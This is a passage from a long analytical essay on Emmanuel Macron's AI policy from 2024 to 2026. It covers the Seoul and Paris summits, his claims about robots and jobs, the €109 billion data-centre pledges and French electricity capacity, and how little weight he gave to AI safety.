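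Macron had joined an AI safety summit by video from Paris hours before the Élysée meeting. South Korea and Britain hosted the summit, the successor to the one at Bletchley Park, in Seoul and online. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the leaders' session ran from 8:30 to 10:12 p.m. in Japan, or 1:30 to 3:12 p.m. in Paris. The French culture minister's diary lists the Élysée gathering at 6 p.m.

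The joint texts from the AI Seoul Summit do not record what each leader said, so the best evidence of Macron's position there is what France accepted. The *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024) lists France among ten countries that, with the EU, recognised safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024), the same governments affirmed the importance of working together on safety research. Neither text is binding, and China joined only the ministers' meeting the next day.

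The new promises from companies were more specific. Newsday (2024) reported that Mistral was one of 16 companies that signed safety commitments. Each agreed to define what level of severe risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Mensch had argued the year before that governments should regulate harmful uses and not the models themselves. By signing, his company voluntarily accepted that a model itself could be too dangerous to develop or release.

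The summit also created a network of public institutes for testing AI. Britain and the United States already had one each, and Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced theirs, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. France signed the statement of intent but did not announce its own institute until early 2025.

French officials told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics at the summit Macron was to host in Paris. The summit's new name, the AI Action Summit, also dropped the word "safety". CSIS saw Macron's five areas as another clue that safety would have a smaller place there, but they are much weaker evidence than the officials' statement, because he was presenting a programme for French industry to a French industry audience.

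### The CNBC interview

Two days after the Élysée meeting, Macron gave an interview in English to Andrew Ross Sorkin of the American business channel CNBC (2024), which published excerpts from an unofficial transcript. He called AI "a huge revolution" that would transform education, democracy and work. He said Europe had to accelerate, innovate and invest, while "regulating at the appropriate scale, meaning the global one". He had asked for global regulation on the same channel a year earlier, but this time he presented it and acceleration as two halves of one policy.

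Sorkin asked Macron what he would do if Microsoft tried to buy Mistral. Macron said he would "prefer them to become independent and to grow on their own". He accused large technology companies of buying innovative rivals to stop them from becoming a threat, and he called it "insane" that all the giants should come from China and the United States. He did not say he would block a sale, although French law allows the economy minister to refuse foreign takeovers in sensitive technologies, including AI. He did not seem troubled that Microsoft already had a small stake in Mistral and a partnership with it.

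He also wanted Mistral to succeed for a diplomatic reason. He said that the more European players there were, the more European governments would be "in the same discussion" as the American and Chinese ones. He had made the same argument in *Wired* in 2018, but now he could point to a specific company.

Macron supported protecting intellectual property but was vague about how to do it. OpenAI had just withdrawn a synthetic voice that resembled the actress Scarlett Johansson's, and Sorkin asked whether AI should be allowed to imitate people. Macron answered that he used AI himself, including Mistral's, to translate his speeches. He said that artists and writers needed protection, and that only global rules involving the United States and China could provide it. Yet Europe had just acted alone on copyright through the AI Act, which required summaries of training data. France had made its support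 for the Act conditional on protecting business secrets.

In the interview, Macron said of climate policy that Europeans had "regulated much more than the others" without investing enough. The remark is easy to misread as being about the AI Act because it sounds like his complaint about that law.

### Robots and jobs

Sorkin told Macron that Mensch considered a revolution in the workplace the biggest risk of AI. Macron replied that it was "not just a risk". He said AI would raise productivity, many people would need retraining, and governments should use AI to replace bad jobs while creating as many good ones as possible. He added that AI had to be "at the service of humanity" and that treating it as a substitute for humanity was an "awful project". In context, he was talking about AI replacing workers, not about humans losing control of it.

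He defended his optimism by pointing to the 1990s, when, he said, people feared that robots would take their jobs. He argued that high-wage countries that adopted robots anyway kept their factories, while the French "didn't want to have robots" and lost much more of their industry (CNBC).

The basic comparison holds for Germany. It has more than twice as many industrial robots per manufacturing worker as France, and manufacturing makes up nearly a fifth of its economy, compared with about a tenth of France's. But the robots may be partly a result of Germany's success, because a car maker with many orders has more reason to buy them. France also had high payroll taxes, and its car makers moved much of their production to cheaper countries. A comparison of two countries cannot separate these causes.

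Economists have tried to do better by comparing firms and regions.

| Study | What the economists compared | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Aghion, Antonin, Bunel and Jaravel | French manufacturing, 1994 to 2015 | Automation raised employment in plants and firms; across whole industries it did so only where there was foreign competition |
| Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo | French manufacturers, 2010 to 2015 | Firms that bought robots hired more people, but their competitors lost more jobs than this |
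| Dauth, Findeisen, Suedekum and Woessner | German regions, 1994 to 2014 | Robots reduced manufacturing jobs, and new service jobs made up for the loss |
| Acemoglu and Restrepo | American regions, 1990 to 2007 | Each extra robot per thousand workers lowered employment and wages |

The study by Aghion, who also co-led the AI commission, supports Macron most directly. If a French parts maker automates and its Italian rival does not, the French firm can cut its prices and take the Italian firm's customers, so jobs grow in France. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo found the same effect within France, where firms that automated gained jobs while their competitors lost them. Both results are compatible with Macron's claim that a country which refuses robots loses factories to countries that accept them. They do not mean that robots create jobs overall, and if every country automates at once, no country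 gains an advantage over the others.

The German result also limits how much optimism the analogy can justify. Germany kept its industry, as Macron said, but robots still reduced the number of factory jobs. Most existing factory workers stayed with their employers, while young people found fewer factory openings and went into services.

This history is also hard to apply to AI. German workers who could no longer get factory jobs could turn to services, but much of the work AI can do is in services, such as translation, accounting and customer support. If AI takes over tasks in both sectors, it is less clear where the next jobs will come from. The gain that Aghion and his colleagues found also does not apply to employers without foreign rivals, such as hairdressers and town halls.

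The robot story also supports using AI more than building it. French factories in the 1990s could have gained most of the benefit of robots by buying them from Japan or Germany. If the story is the right guide, France should get its hospitals, banks and manufacturers to use AI quickly, whoever built it. The story does little to support spending public money on a French rival to OpenAI, for which Macron needed his other argument, about independence.

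### What "regulate globally" commits anyone to

No global AI regulator existed in May 2024. The closest thing to a worldwide law was a treaty on AI and human rights that the Council of Europe had adopted four days before the Élysée meeting. China had no part in the treaty, which binds the states that ratify it but lets them choose how to apply it to private companies, leaves out national security, and does not require anyone to test powerful models.

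Macron's phrase could have two nearly opposite meanings. Europe might apply strict rules and press others to adopt them, or it might hold back until others move. The Council of the EU gave the AI Act its final approval on the day of the Élysée meeting, so European rules were coming anyway. But much still depended on how strictly the Commission enforced them and what went into the codes of practice. The French government would push for demanding codes if it took the first view and light ones if it took the second.

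Elsewhere in the interview, Macron strongly defended regional rules. He said he did not regulate American companies in America, but "when you operate in the European continent, you have to respect European rules". He was referring to privacy, personal data and threats to democracy, including fake news made with AI (CNBC). He evidently thought Europe was large enough to regulate those harms itself. In the interview he asked for global rules to protect artists, although the need for such rules is greater for dangers such as an engineered epidemic.

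His remarks on tax followed the same pattern. He told Sorkin he had abolished France's wealth tax and now supported a global one, because a national tax drives talented people away. Someone can hold this view sincerely, but the rich pay less as long as no global tax exists. France had taken a different approach to technology companies. In 2019 it introduced its own 3% tax on the revenue of large digital firms and promised to withdraw it once there was an international agreement. This gave other governments a reason to negotiate, although the United States threatened tariffs in return. On AI, France had spent the previous autumn trying to weaken the European rules that might have given other governments a similar reason to negotiate.

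Global rules would need national or European authorities to enforce them. A United Nations agency sets safety standards for civil aviation, but it relies on governments to ground aircraft. If countries agreed that developers must test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons, an authority in Europe would still have to check Mistral's tests and have the power to stop a release.

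Before global rules exist, a head of government who wants them can publish the duties he would accept for his own country's companies, offer to impose them as soon as named rivals do the same, and pay for the necessary testers. In the interview, Macron named the United States and China as the main countries that had to take part, and said the Paris summit would discuss the big questions, including intellectual property. He did not propose any specific duty for developers. Two years later, at the G7 summit in Évian, he was still calling for stronger international regulation, according to DPA's *Macron calls for global AI rules, warns of risks to democracies* (2026).

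## "Plug, baby, plug": the investment pitch of 9 and 10 February 2025

Macron used the opening of the Paris summit to persuade companies to build AI infrastructure in France. He spoke to CNN on 6 February 2025 and to France 2 television on 9 February, posted a comic video of himself, and closed the summit's first day with a speech at the Grand Palais on 10 February. His main announcement was €109 billion of mostly private investment. This suited Macron because his prime minister had no majority in the National Assembly, and private investment did not need a parliamentary vote.

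Two events in January had unsettled the French technology industry. On 21 January OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for American data centres. The same week, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones and had apparently cost far less to train. Kritik Bakış's *The 15 days that upended Macron’s vision for European AI* (2025), a republished article, describes an "anxious" lunch at the Élysée in mid-January, whose guests included Arthur Mensch of Mistral and the billionaire Xavier Niel. DeepSeek's success suggested that a clever team could catch up with less money and electricity, but Macron's February announcements mostly responded to Stargate, which suggested that Europe needed far more of both.

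### The montage and the two interviews

A deepfake is a video, image or recording in which AI gives someone another person's face or voice. The montage Macron posted put his face into a 1980s disco song, a hair tutorial and the television series *MacGyver*. French social media users had been sharing such clips for months. Macron himself then appeared and said, "It's pretty well done, it made me laugh," according to the BBC's *Macron shares his deepfakes for AI summit attention*. He added that AI could change health care and energy, and that France and Europe had to be at the heart of the revolution, partly "to promote our own principles".

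Macron had sounded more worried in October 2024, when he told the American magazine *Variety* that deepfakes could be a form of harassment and could upset democracies by spreading false information. He wanted to make the people who spread them responsible for moderating them. Some experts told the BBC that his montage made deepfakes seem normal, which would make fakes harder to spot. But Macron had chosen to share these clips, and few viewers would believe he had really recorded a hair tutorial. He could consistently laugh at them and still want rules for fakes that humiliate a schoolgirl or invent a politician's confession. Still, the video had millions of views, and the remarks the BBC quotes from it contain no warning about harmful deepfakes.

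Macron was gloomier on CNN, where he told the presenter Richard Quest, "We are not in the race today, let's be clear as Europe," although he ranked France first within Europe (rush transcript of *Quest Means Business*, 2025). He feared that Europeans would use AI invented in the United States or China and "not be the one to control ours". By control he meant owning and producing the technology, not people's ability to stop an AI system that misbehaved.

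Macron wanted European leaders to spend February and March "killing some crazy regulations", and to reassess, postpone or cancel anything that damaged the competitiveness of European industry. He did not name the AI Act, though this sounds like an attack on it. His examples were financial rules that affect how banks and insurers invest Europeans' savings, and the 27 sets of national rules a start-up has to deal with. He also said that Europe should "synchronize with the US". Taken literally, that would have meant much weaker European AI rules, because the United States had no equivalent of the AI Act and Donald Trump had revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January.

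Neither Macron nor Quest mentioned any harm that AI might do. Quest asked about competitiveness, tariffs and whether Macron was the right person for the task, so the omission reflects Quest's interests as well as Macron's.

CNN's written report *Europe ‘not in the AI race today,’ French President Macron says*, by Ataman and Quest, puts Europe's share of global computing power at 3–5% and says Macron wanted Europe to build 20% of the world's data centres. He had set nearly the same target at the Sorbonne in 2024. In February 2025 he said financing would be key, especially from the United States and the Gulf.

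Three days later, Macron announced some of that financing on France 2. He put it at €109 billion "in the coming years" and called it "the equivalent for France" of Stargate (Piquard, *IA*, *Le Monde*, 2025). When the interviewer asked about the environmental impact, Macron replied that French data centres would be "clean" because France used nuclear power where the Americans used oil and gas. He added that households would not go short of electricity because France exported it.

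### The speech at the Grand Palais

Macron began in French by talking about the venue, the Grand Palais. It dated from 1900, when France and Europe were embracing an era of progress, and he wanted the summit to express the same belief in progress. He then switched to English and went through France's advantages.

Macron's first point was talent, with his existing target of training 100,000 AI specialists a year. On data centres, he declared, "We are back in the race now." He had told CNN the opposite four days earlier, though he was talking about Europe as a whole. The state and local authorities had identified 35 sites for data centres, and nuclear power stations could supply low-carbon electricity whenever operators needed it. He said his "good friend" across the ocean said "drill, baby, drill", Trump's slogan for producing more oil and gas, but in France "it's just 'plug, baby, plug'".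 *Macron promotes France's electric-powered AI*, a short Reuters dispatch by Dastin and Howcroft (2025), centred on this line.

Macron defended "buy European" as normal behaviour, saying that Americans, Chinese and Indians all prefer a good product made at home. He praised Peugeot and Citroën for signing an agreement with Mistral that day, but did not propose requiring anyone to buy European. A voluntary preference helps Mistral only if its products are nearly as good as OpenAI's, because a car maker that accepts a worse system is at a disadvantage against its competitors.

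He then promised simpler rules in France and Europe. Investors had told him again that day that the authorities were too slow, so he offered them the "Notre-Dame" approach: "You decide, you streamline all the procedures, somebody is in charge and you deliver." The cathedral had reopened in December 2024 after the fire of April 2019.

Notre-Dame was easier to rebuild in several ways. Parliament passed a special law that allowed exceptions to planning and procurement rules, a retired general ran the works, and donors promised more than €800 million. The state owned the building, and almost everyone wanted it restored. The data centres are dozens of separate private projects, some of their neighbours will object, and any of the investors can withdraw. Each large site also needs a high-voltage connection, and the lines and transformers take time to build even if permits are granted quickly.

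Macron also wanted to use the Notre-Dame approach to authorise AI products for the market, and he had just mentioned clinical trials as another area where Europe was slow. Speed is riskier here than with building permits. If a regulator takes six months to examine a diagnostic system, some of that time may be wasted on paperwork, but some may be needed to discover that the system misses tumours in certain patients. "Let's rush," Macron said. "This is what we need." He did not say whether he wanted officials to carry out the same checks faster or drop some of them.

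### What he said about harm

Macron addressed harm in a few sentences in French near the beginning of the speech. He said France would continue to defend copyright and the related rights of performers and publishers, preserve human creativity, and protect children and adolescents, though he did not say from what. He said AI systems would be "assistants" that helped people go faster without making them give up the world they believed in. In English he mentioned "smart regulation" and the public interest, but left both for the next day's meeting with heads of state and government. The Independent's *‘Long live AI’* presents the remarks on copyright and creativity as promises about regulation, but in the transcript Macron does not say how he would protect either.

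Macron does not mention catastrophic risk in the transcript, whether from misuse or loss of control. He also leaves out bias, disinformation and job losses, all of which he had discussed before.

Transcription errors are unlikely to have removed a warning about engineered epidemics or AI systems that escape human control. The transcript has "healthy" where Macron almost certainly named Helsing, the defence company, and "depend the single market" where he must have said "deepen". Errors like these affect single words. A warning would have taken at least a sentence or two, and some of it would have survived.

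The audience explains much of the omission, since investors wanted to hear about land, electricity and permits. But Macron did mention copyright, an unwelcome subject for AI companies because strict enforcement could stop them from training models on books and newspapers. He would have risked little by also mentioning safety tests, since Google, OpenAI and Mistral had all signed safety commitments in Seoul nine months earlier. Authors, musicians and parents are also large and well-organised groups in France, while few French voters were asking him about engineered pandemics. Catastrophic risk was probably not a concern he felt he had to raise with every audience.

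Some commentators went further. *French Tech* (2025), a blog's repost of a Bloomberg column, is headlined "Macron's €109 Billion 'Adieu' to All the AI Doomerism". "Doomerism" is a mocking term for the belief that AI will probably end in disaster. Macron did not attack that belief in the speech, and his earlier public statements do not show that he ever held it.

### Was there enough electricity?

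The size of a data centre is usually given in gigawatts (GW). To compare France's net exports of about 90 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024 with the planned data centres, one has to divide them by the 8,784 hours in that year, which gives the average surplus:

90,000 gigawatt-hours ÷ 8,784 hours ≈ 10.2 GW.

That would be enough to run ten campuses of the size the United Arab Emirates had just promised, continuously and at full power. Macron was therefore right that France could supply the first large projects. But the plans grew quickly. Clubic's *Sommet de Paris sur l'IA* (2026), an account of the government's one-year review, reports that companies had reserved 5.8 GW for future sites by February 2026. *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges* (Chang, 2026) puts investors' promises in June 2026 at about 10 GW. LeMagIT's *Datacenters pour l'IA* reports that by early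 2026 the authorities had identified 63 sites, with planned connections totalling 28.6 GW.

| Data centres | Power at full use | Share of the average surplus in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Emirati campus, as announced in February 2025 | 1 GW | 10% |
| Power reserved by February 2026 | 5.8 GW | 57% |
| Promises of June 2026 | About 10 GW | 98% |
| All 63 sites | 28.6 GW | 280% |

These rows overlap, so they can't be added together. Data centres tend to use less power than their connections allow, especially in their first years, and some of the 63 sites may never find an investor. But if all 63 ran at full power, they would use about 250 TWh a year, nearly half of what France generated in 2024.

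The surplus also varies widely around that average, both within a year and from one year to the next. Data centres run day and night, but the surplus can shrink or disappear on a cold winter evening because many French homes have electric heating. In 2022 corrosion in the pipes of several reactors forced EDF, the state electricity company, to shut them for repairs, and France became a net importer of electricity. Macron told his audience that nuclear power produced more than 75% of French electricity, but its share in 2024 was about 67%.

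Other users will want the same electricity. Piquard notes that Marseille had considered a moratorium on new data centres because of pressure on the local grid, and that organisations such as The Shift Project expected data centres to compete with electric cars and new factories. In December 2025 the national competition authority also warned about pressure on water, rare metals and land, although it thought AI might offset part of it (Autorité de la concurrence, *Les questions concurrentielles relatives à l’impact énergétique et environnemental de l’Intelligence Artificielle*, 2025).

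Macron's claim that the data centres would be "clean" is fair if one counts only the electricity they use, since nearly all French generation is low-carbon. But France's electricity exports already replace some gas and coal power in neighbouring countries. If a data centre near Lille uses electricity that would otherwise have gone to Germany, a German gas plant may have to make up the difference. Building in France therefore helps the climate much more if the alternative is a site in Texas with its own gas turbines than if it is a site just across the border.

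"It's ready" was the weakest part of the claim, because spare electricity is of little use to a site without a grid connection. Clubic reported that the government and RTE, which runs the high-voltage grid, later created a fast track for five priority sites. Even on the fast track, a connection takes three to four years.

### Who promised the €109 billion

Macron called the money private investment, but some reports made it sound like public spending. *Macron says France will apply 'Notre Dame strategy' on AI* (Hallam, 2025) refers to "French plans to invest" it, and *France announces €109B investment to boost AI ecosystem* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) describes an "investment initiative" announced by Macron. Piquard lists the largest amounts announced that week.

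| Investor | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A French-Emirati consortium including MGX | €30–50 billion | A data-centre campus |
| Brookfield, a Canadian asset manager | €20 billion by 2030 | A very large data centre at Cambrai in northern France, and related infrastructure |
| Bpifrance, the state investment bank | €10 billion by 2029 | The French AI sector |
| Iliad, Xavier Niel's telecoms group | €3 billion | Mostly data centres |
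| Mistral AI | "Several billion" | A data centre in Essonne, south of Paris |

The first four add up to between €63 billion and €83 billion. If all of them count towards the €109 billion total, Mistral and the remaining investors account for €26–46 billion. The Emirati range alone makes €20 billion uncertain, nearly a fifth of the total, so the total is stated much more precisely than its parts justify. If it includes Bpifrance's €10 billion, the money is not all private, because Bpifrance belongs to the public sector.

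Macron said the summit "confirmed" these investments, but most were closer to pledges. An investor can drop a pledge at little cost until they have bought land, paid for a grid connection and signed construction contracts. The Emirati consortium had not announced a location when Macron gave his interview to France 2. Cambrai had a site and a developer, Brookfield's subsidiary Data4, but was to be built gradually. EY's *Etude d’impact économique, social et environnemental de la filière des datacenters* (2025), a study of the data centre industry, assumed that 400 of the planned 1,000 megawatts (MW) would be in place by 2030.

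The foreign investment also drew criticism over sovereignty. Aurélien Lopez-Liguori, a far-right member of parliament, accused Macron of begging at the Grand Palais for money from "the Emiratis and the Canadians" (Assemblée nationale's *Souveraineté en matière d’intelligence artificielle*). Macron had partly answered this on CNN, where he complained that Europeans' savings were "leaking" to the American economy and asked for financial reforms to keep more of them in Europe. Until such reforms take effect, a country that wants data centres quickly has to take foreign capital.

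A data centre in France must obey French law, and in an emergency the government could shut it down or seize it. But in normal times its owner decides which customers get the computing power. A Canadian fund that rents its machines to OpenAI does little for Macron's aim of controlling European AI, except through taxes and some jobs. *Behind the data center boom in France* (2026), a critical investigation by the Observatoire des multinationales, argues that large American technology companies and the financial sector stood to gain most from the policy. Contracts with Mistral or French public laboratories would do more for sovereignty, but Macron's total does not show how much of the computing power those customers would get.

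### The comparison with Stargate

Macron told the Grand Palais audience that the French investment was "exactly the same" as recent American announcements "if we compare France to the US, as a market". The European Correspondent's *Artificial intelligence's new eldorado* (2025) reports the comparison as one relative to GDP. With Piquard's conversion of Stargate's $500 billion into €485 billion, the figures are roughly these:

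| | France | United States (Stargate) |
|---|---|---|
| Amount announced | €109 billion | €485 billion |
| Per inhabitant | €1,590 | €1,430 |
| Share of one year's GDP | 3.7% | 1.7% |

The French pledges were slightly larger than Stargate per head and more than twice as large relative to GDP, so Macron, if anything, understated their relative size. But he was comparing one American project with a €109 billion total for many projects across France. Microsoft alone expected to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in the financial year then under way, more than half of it in the United States, and Google, Amazon and Meta had large programmes too. Stargate also had a four-year schedule, whereas the French pledges ran over different periods.

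The French plan looks much smaller when compared with total American capacity. The Groupe d'études géopolitiques (2025), a Paris think tank, proposed that France have at least 10% of America's AI computing capacity, or about 5–6 GW, by 2028. It estimated that a more ambitious goal for 2030 would cost France €250–300 billion.

How much data centre capacity €109 billion would buy depends mostly on whether the sum has to cover the chips. LeMagIT reports that the American company Equinix is planning a campus of 250 to 380 MW in Bordeaux, where the buildings would cost about €3 billion and filling them with AI servers another €12 billion. At those prices, €109 billion would pay for 9 to 14 GW of buildings, but only about 2 to 3 GW of working AI data centres. The capacity for buildings alone would exceed the think tank's minimum, while the capacity with servers included would be about half of it.

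### What followed by the summer of 2026

A year after the summit, the government reported progress on land and electricity. More than 75% of the companies involved had found a site, according to Clubic. In January 2026 the Ministère chargé de l'Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique (2026) claimed that the projects were "gradually" taking shape. LeMagIT reports that about ten of the 13 operators that had made promises were planning work on 26 of the 63 sites. Its summary says construction had been "launched" at those 26, but the article says only that work was "planned".

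Fouju, south-east of Paris, became the site of the campus backed by MGX, with Bpifrance, Mistral and the American chip company Nvidia as partners. Alliancy's *La France s’impose dans la bataille européenne des infrastructures d’IA* (2026) puts the first phase at €7.5–8.5 billion, or 15–28% of the €30–50 billion announced in 2025. The campus is planned to reach 240 MW at the end of 2027 and 700 MW two years later (Clubic). Another operator, OpCore, plans to spend about €4 billion on a data centre at a former EDF power station in Montereau.

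Some of this investment would have come to France anyway. LeMagIT reports that Equinix first intended to build an internet hub in Bordeaux and recently converted the project to AI. At Escaudain in the north, the local authorities had been expected to sell the land to Amazon for ordinary cloud services, but Data4 now plans a €5 billion AI site there. In both cases, France gains AI capacity but loses another project that a company had wanted to build.

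One established operator told an Assemblée nationale hearing that it had met the commitments it made to Macron in May 2025, often ahead of time. It had invested €2.5 billion in France since 1999 and planned another €5.2 billion by 2030. The new investment required even an experienced firm to build at many times its usual pace, and it amounted to less than 5% of the headline sum.

Investment pledges grew again on 1 June 2026 at Choose France, Macron's annual event for foreign investors. He announced €93 billion across all industries, including €45 billion by 2031 for SoftBank's data centres in northern France, according to Boursorama's *Choose France* (2026). Brookfield raised its pledge from €20 billion to as much as €30 billion. Macron said that Europe was "clearly" catching up in computing capacity. Data centres need a lot of equipment and few people, and the €93 billion would create 15,600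 jobs, or one for every €6 million.

Chang gives a higher figure of more than €110 billion for AI and data centres alone, probably because Chang counts all of the €75 billion that SoftBank hoped to reach eventually. Alliancy found that some of the announcements were about projects Macron had already presented at the AI summit, so adding either total to the €109 billion of 2025 would count some projects twice.

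Macron staked his "credibility" on carrying out the investments, according to AFP's *Macron announces 93 bn euros in 'Choose France' foreign investments* (2026). In *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch*, Stanciuc (2026) described Macron's case for France as "built on other people's billions". Officials and investors warned that grid connections and permits could delay the work (Chang).

France had about 1.5 GW of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, according to *Francja ma dość. Wyda 110 mld euro na własne SI*, a report on the Polish technology site Telepolis. The "Notre-Dame" approach had become a service run from the president's office. It gave each investor a single contact and steered projects towards old industrial sites that already had high-voltage lines. Even so, Brookfield did not expect power for its project until 2029. The first phase at Fouju should open at the end of 2027,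 Equinix's campus in 2028, and SoftBank's first group of data centres by 2031. Macron's term ends in May 2027, so his successor will decide whether the president's office keeps helping these investors.

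## Rules, safety and the summit declaration, 11 February 2025

On 11 February 2025 Macron and Modi chaired a session of heads of state and government at the Grand Palais. Macron, who had urged investors to rush the evening before, argued that AI needed international rules, and that these should stop anyone from using it for "mass control or destruction". None of his earlier main statements had come closer to naming a catastrophic risk from AI. The declaration that France and India presented that day does not mention catastrophic harm. The United States and Britain refused to sign it, for very different reasons.

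### Vance's speech and Macron's answer

JD Vance, three weeks into his term as US vice-president, spoke before Macron's closing address. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he said. *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025) describes his speech as putting innovation above regulation and international accords. Vance objected to two European laws in particular, the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to moderate content. He thought both imposed unacceptable costs on smaller companies, according to *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025). He also warned that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology firms, as quoted in *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI* (Bloomberg Government, 2025).

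Vance acknowledged one severe danger when he promised to stop adversaries from "attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people". His remedy was to guard American technology against theft. In the reported passages he did not ask for tests of what American companies were building, although if AI could threaten a whole population in the hands of a foreign state, an accident at an American laboratory might do so too.

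Vance had left by the time Macron closed the session. "We need these rules for AI to move forward," Macron said. NDTV's *"Need Rules" for AI development, Says French President Emmanuel Macron* calls this an apparent rebuff. Bloomberg Government's translation has "to progress" instead of "to move forward". Macron also called global rules "the foundation, alongside innovation and acceleration" of an AI that would last, according to The Standard's *Vance puts Europe China on notice over AI regulation*.

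Macron and Vance disagreed less than the word "rebuff" suggests. Vance attacked European regulation, which Macron had been criticising for more than a year, and in his closing address Macron said he too favoured cutting red tape. Tech Policy Press' *At Paris AI Summit, US, EU, Other Nations Lay Out Divergent Goals* quotes Vance as wanting "international regulatory regimes" that foster AI "rather than strangle it". They therefore differed mainly over how strict the rules should be, and the reports quote no specific duty that Macron wanted to impose on developers. On the same day, the European Commission decided to withdraw a proposed law that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue.

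### The two speeches compared

Macron took three messages from the summit, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Emmanuel Macron at Paris AI summit*: it was time for innovation and rapid acceleration, the world had to build trust, and AI needed international governance. His earlier speech to investors was almost entirely about the first. Press reports of the second day focus mainly on trust and governance.

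Macron had saved the topic of regulation for this session, so the change of tone does not mean he had changed his mind. He also kept some earlier themes. The Associated Press report *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit*, published in the Dayton Daily News, quotes him telling the governments, "We're in the race."

Macron had been more specific with investors, offering them land, electricity and faster permits. Reports of his remarks to governments about rules quote no deadline, budget or enforcement body. The speeches differed partly because he could act on permits with his own government, whereas global rules needed the agreement of the United States and China.

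### "Any subjugation"

"We do not want any subjugation," Macron said, asking for "just and open access to these innovations for the entire planet" (The Express Tribune, *France's Macron calls for equal access to AI for all nations*, 2025, carrying a report by the Turkish agency Anadolu). In context, he meant that some countries might become dependent on others for AI, not that machines might rule people.

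Vance expressed a similar fear, clearly about China, when he warned that countries which bought cheap technology from authoritarian regimes were "chaining" themselves to a master. Macron's remark applied to any dominant power, including the United States. It fits what the Associated Press called his "third way" between the United States and China.

French officials had also come to suspect that some American safety measures served American power. For example, Joe Biden's administration wanted American cloud companies to report foreigners who used their servers to train powerful models. The French AI commission described this as an attempt to slow foreign development, make economic espionage easier and reinforce American domination (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Anne Bouverot, who co-led the commission, later organised the Paris summit as Macron's special envoy.

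The suspicion had some basis, since such reports would tell Washington a good deal about foreign competitors. But the Carnegie Endowment points out that the Americans also imposed reporting duties on their own companies. The rule could also serve safety, even if Washington used the reports for other purposes, because a cloud company would be one of the few outsiders able to notice a group training a model to help design pathogens.

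"Open access" is equally ambiguous. It can mean that a clinic in Senegal can afford to use a good diagnostic system. Developers also use the phrase for open models like Mistral's, which anyone can download, including attackers. Macron did not distinguish between these meanings in the reported remarks. Affordable use would meet most of the need he described, with much less risk than open models.

### Trust as a reason for rules

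In Paris, Macron restated his earlier argument about trust as a warning. If governments and companies broke that trust, he said, AI would "divide the world", some sectors would not adopt it, and within a few years many citizens would say, "We do not want this" (quotations as translated by The Express Tribune).

As in 2018, the argument works mainly for harms that users can see. It could be extended to rarer disasters by analogy with nuclear power, on which France depends more than any other country. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum, although no Italian reactor had failed. Germany decided to close its reactors after the Fukushima accident in Japan. A disaster caused by one AI company could likewise turn the public against all of them.

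That company would bear only part of the cost, so it has too little reason to pay for prevention. Its careful competitors would suffer for its mistake and cannot inspect its models. Binding tests would protect them as well as the public. This is a better case for rules than Macron's because it does not depend on customers being able to recognise an unsafe model. On this argument, rules could also help AI "move forward" without being light.

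### The harms he named

Macron asked for privacy protection, security against cyberattacks and fake information, and respect for creativity. He was also worried about social divisions, and ANI, an Indian news agency, quotes him as saying that AI must not separate older from younger generations, or some parts of a country from others. These concerns are all about present or near-term harms, and he had discussed most of them before.

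The phrase "mass control or destruction" goes further. "Mass control" suggests surveillance of a whole population, and a Chinese vice-premier was among the guests. "Mass" may also apply to "destruction", as in "weapons of mass destruction", or the translation may have made an ordinary phrase about violence sound more precise than it was. If Macron meant mass destruction, the framework he wanted would cover an attacker who used AI to make a pathogen.

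Either way, Macron was talking about misuse. Hallam, Bloomberg Government and The Express Tribune quote him neither on loss of control nor on how the framework would prevent destruction. One passing phrase, which most reporters ignored, shows that he recognised catastrophic misuse as a subject for governments, but it is weak evidence that he gave it much thought.

Macron could draw on the *International AI Safety Report*, which about a hundred experts led by Yoshua Bengio had published on 29 January. Governments had commissioned it at Bletchley Park, and France was one of the 30 countries that nominated advisers to it. The experts found that recent AI systems had some ability to give instructions for reproducing known biological and chemical weapons. They agreed that existing systems were not capable enough to pose a danger of loss of control, but disagreed about the next several years. Some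 thought loss of control in that period was implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

Macron had proposed a panel on AI in 2018, like the one on climate change, and the *International AI Safety Report* was the closest existing equivalent. It was published less than two weeks before the summit and was meant to inform it, but Macron does not mention it in any of the three press accounts.

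Others in Paris did mention the more distant dangers. Two days before the session, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches human ability across the board, was "perhaps five years away" and carried "inherent risk", especially from systems that act on their own. He was optimistic that people could get it right with enough time and care, according to e-mc2.gr's *Engine of inequality*, a repost of a press report. Modi told the leaders that some people worried about machines becoming more intelligent than humans, and answered that only humans held the key to their shared future. That is reassuring if people remain in charge, but the worried experts are asking whether they will. A head of government could therefore raise the subject at this summit without seeming strange or impolite.

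### Where the summit placed safety

The Paris organisers arranged the summit around five themes: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance (AFNU, 2025). Safety came under trust in AI, which also covered fake content and the security of computer systems. The envoy for that theme was Guillaume Poupard, a former head of France's cybersecurity agency.

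The organisers did not give severe risks a prominent place within the theme that these risks shared with other topics, and the money and attention went elsewhere. Current AI, a new foundation for public-interest AI, started with $400 million from governments, charities and companies, but the summit produced no comparable fund for testing the most powerful models. The French Foreign Ministry's official programme, *AI Action Summit*, lists more than a hundred events for 11 February alone, including a business day and discussions of democracy and the environment.

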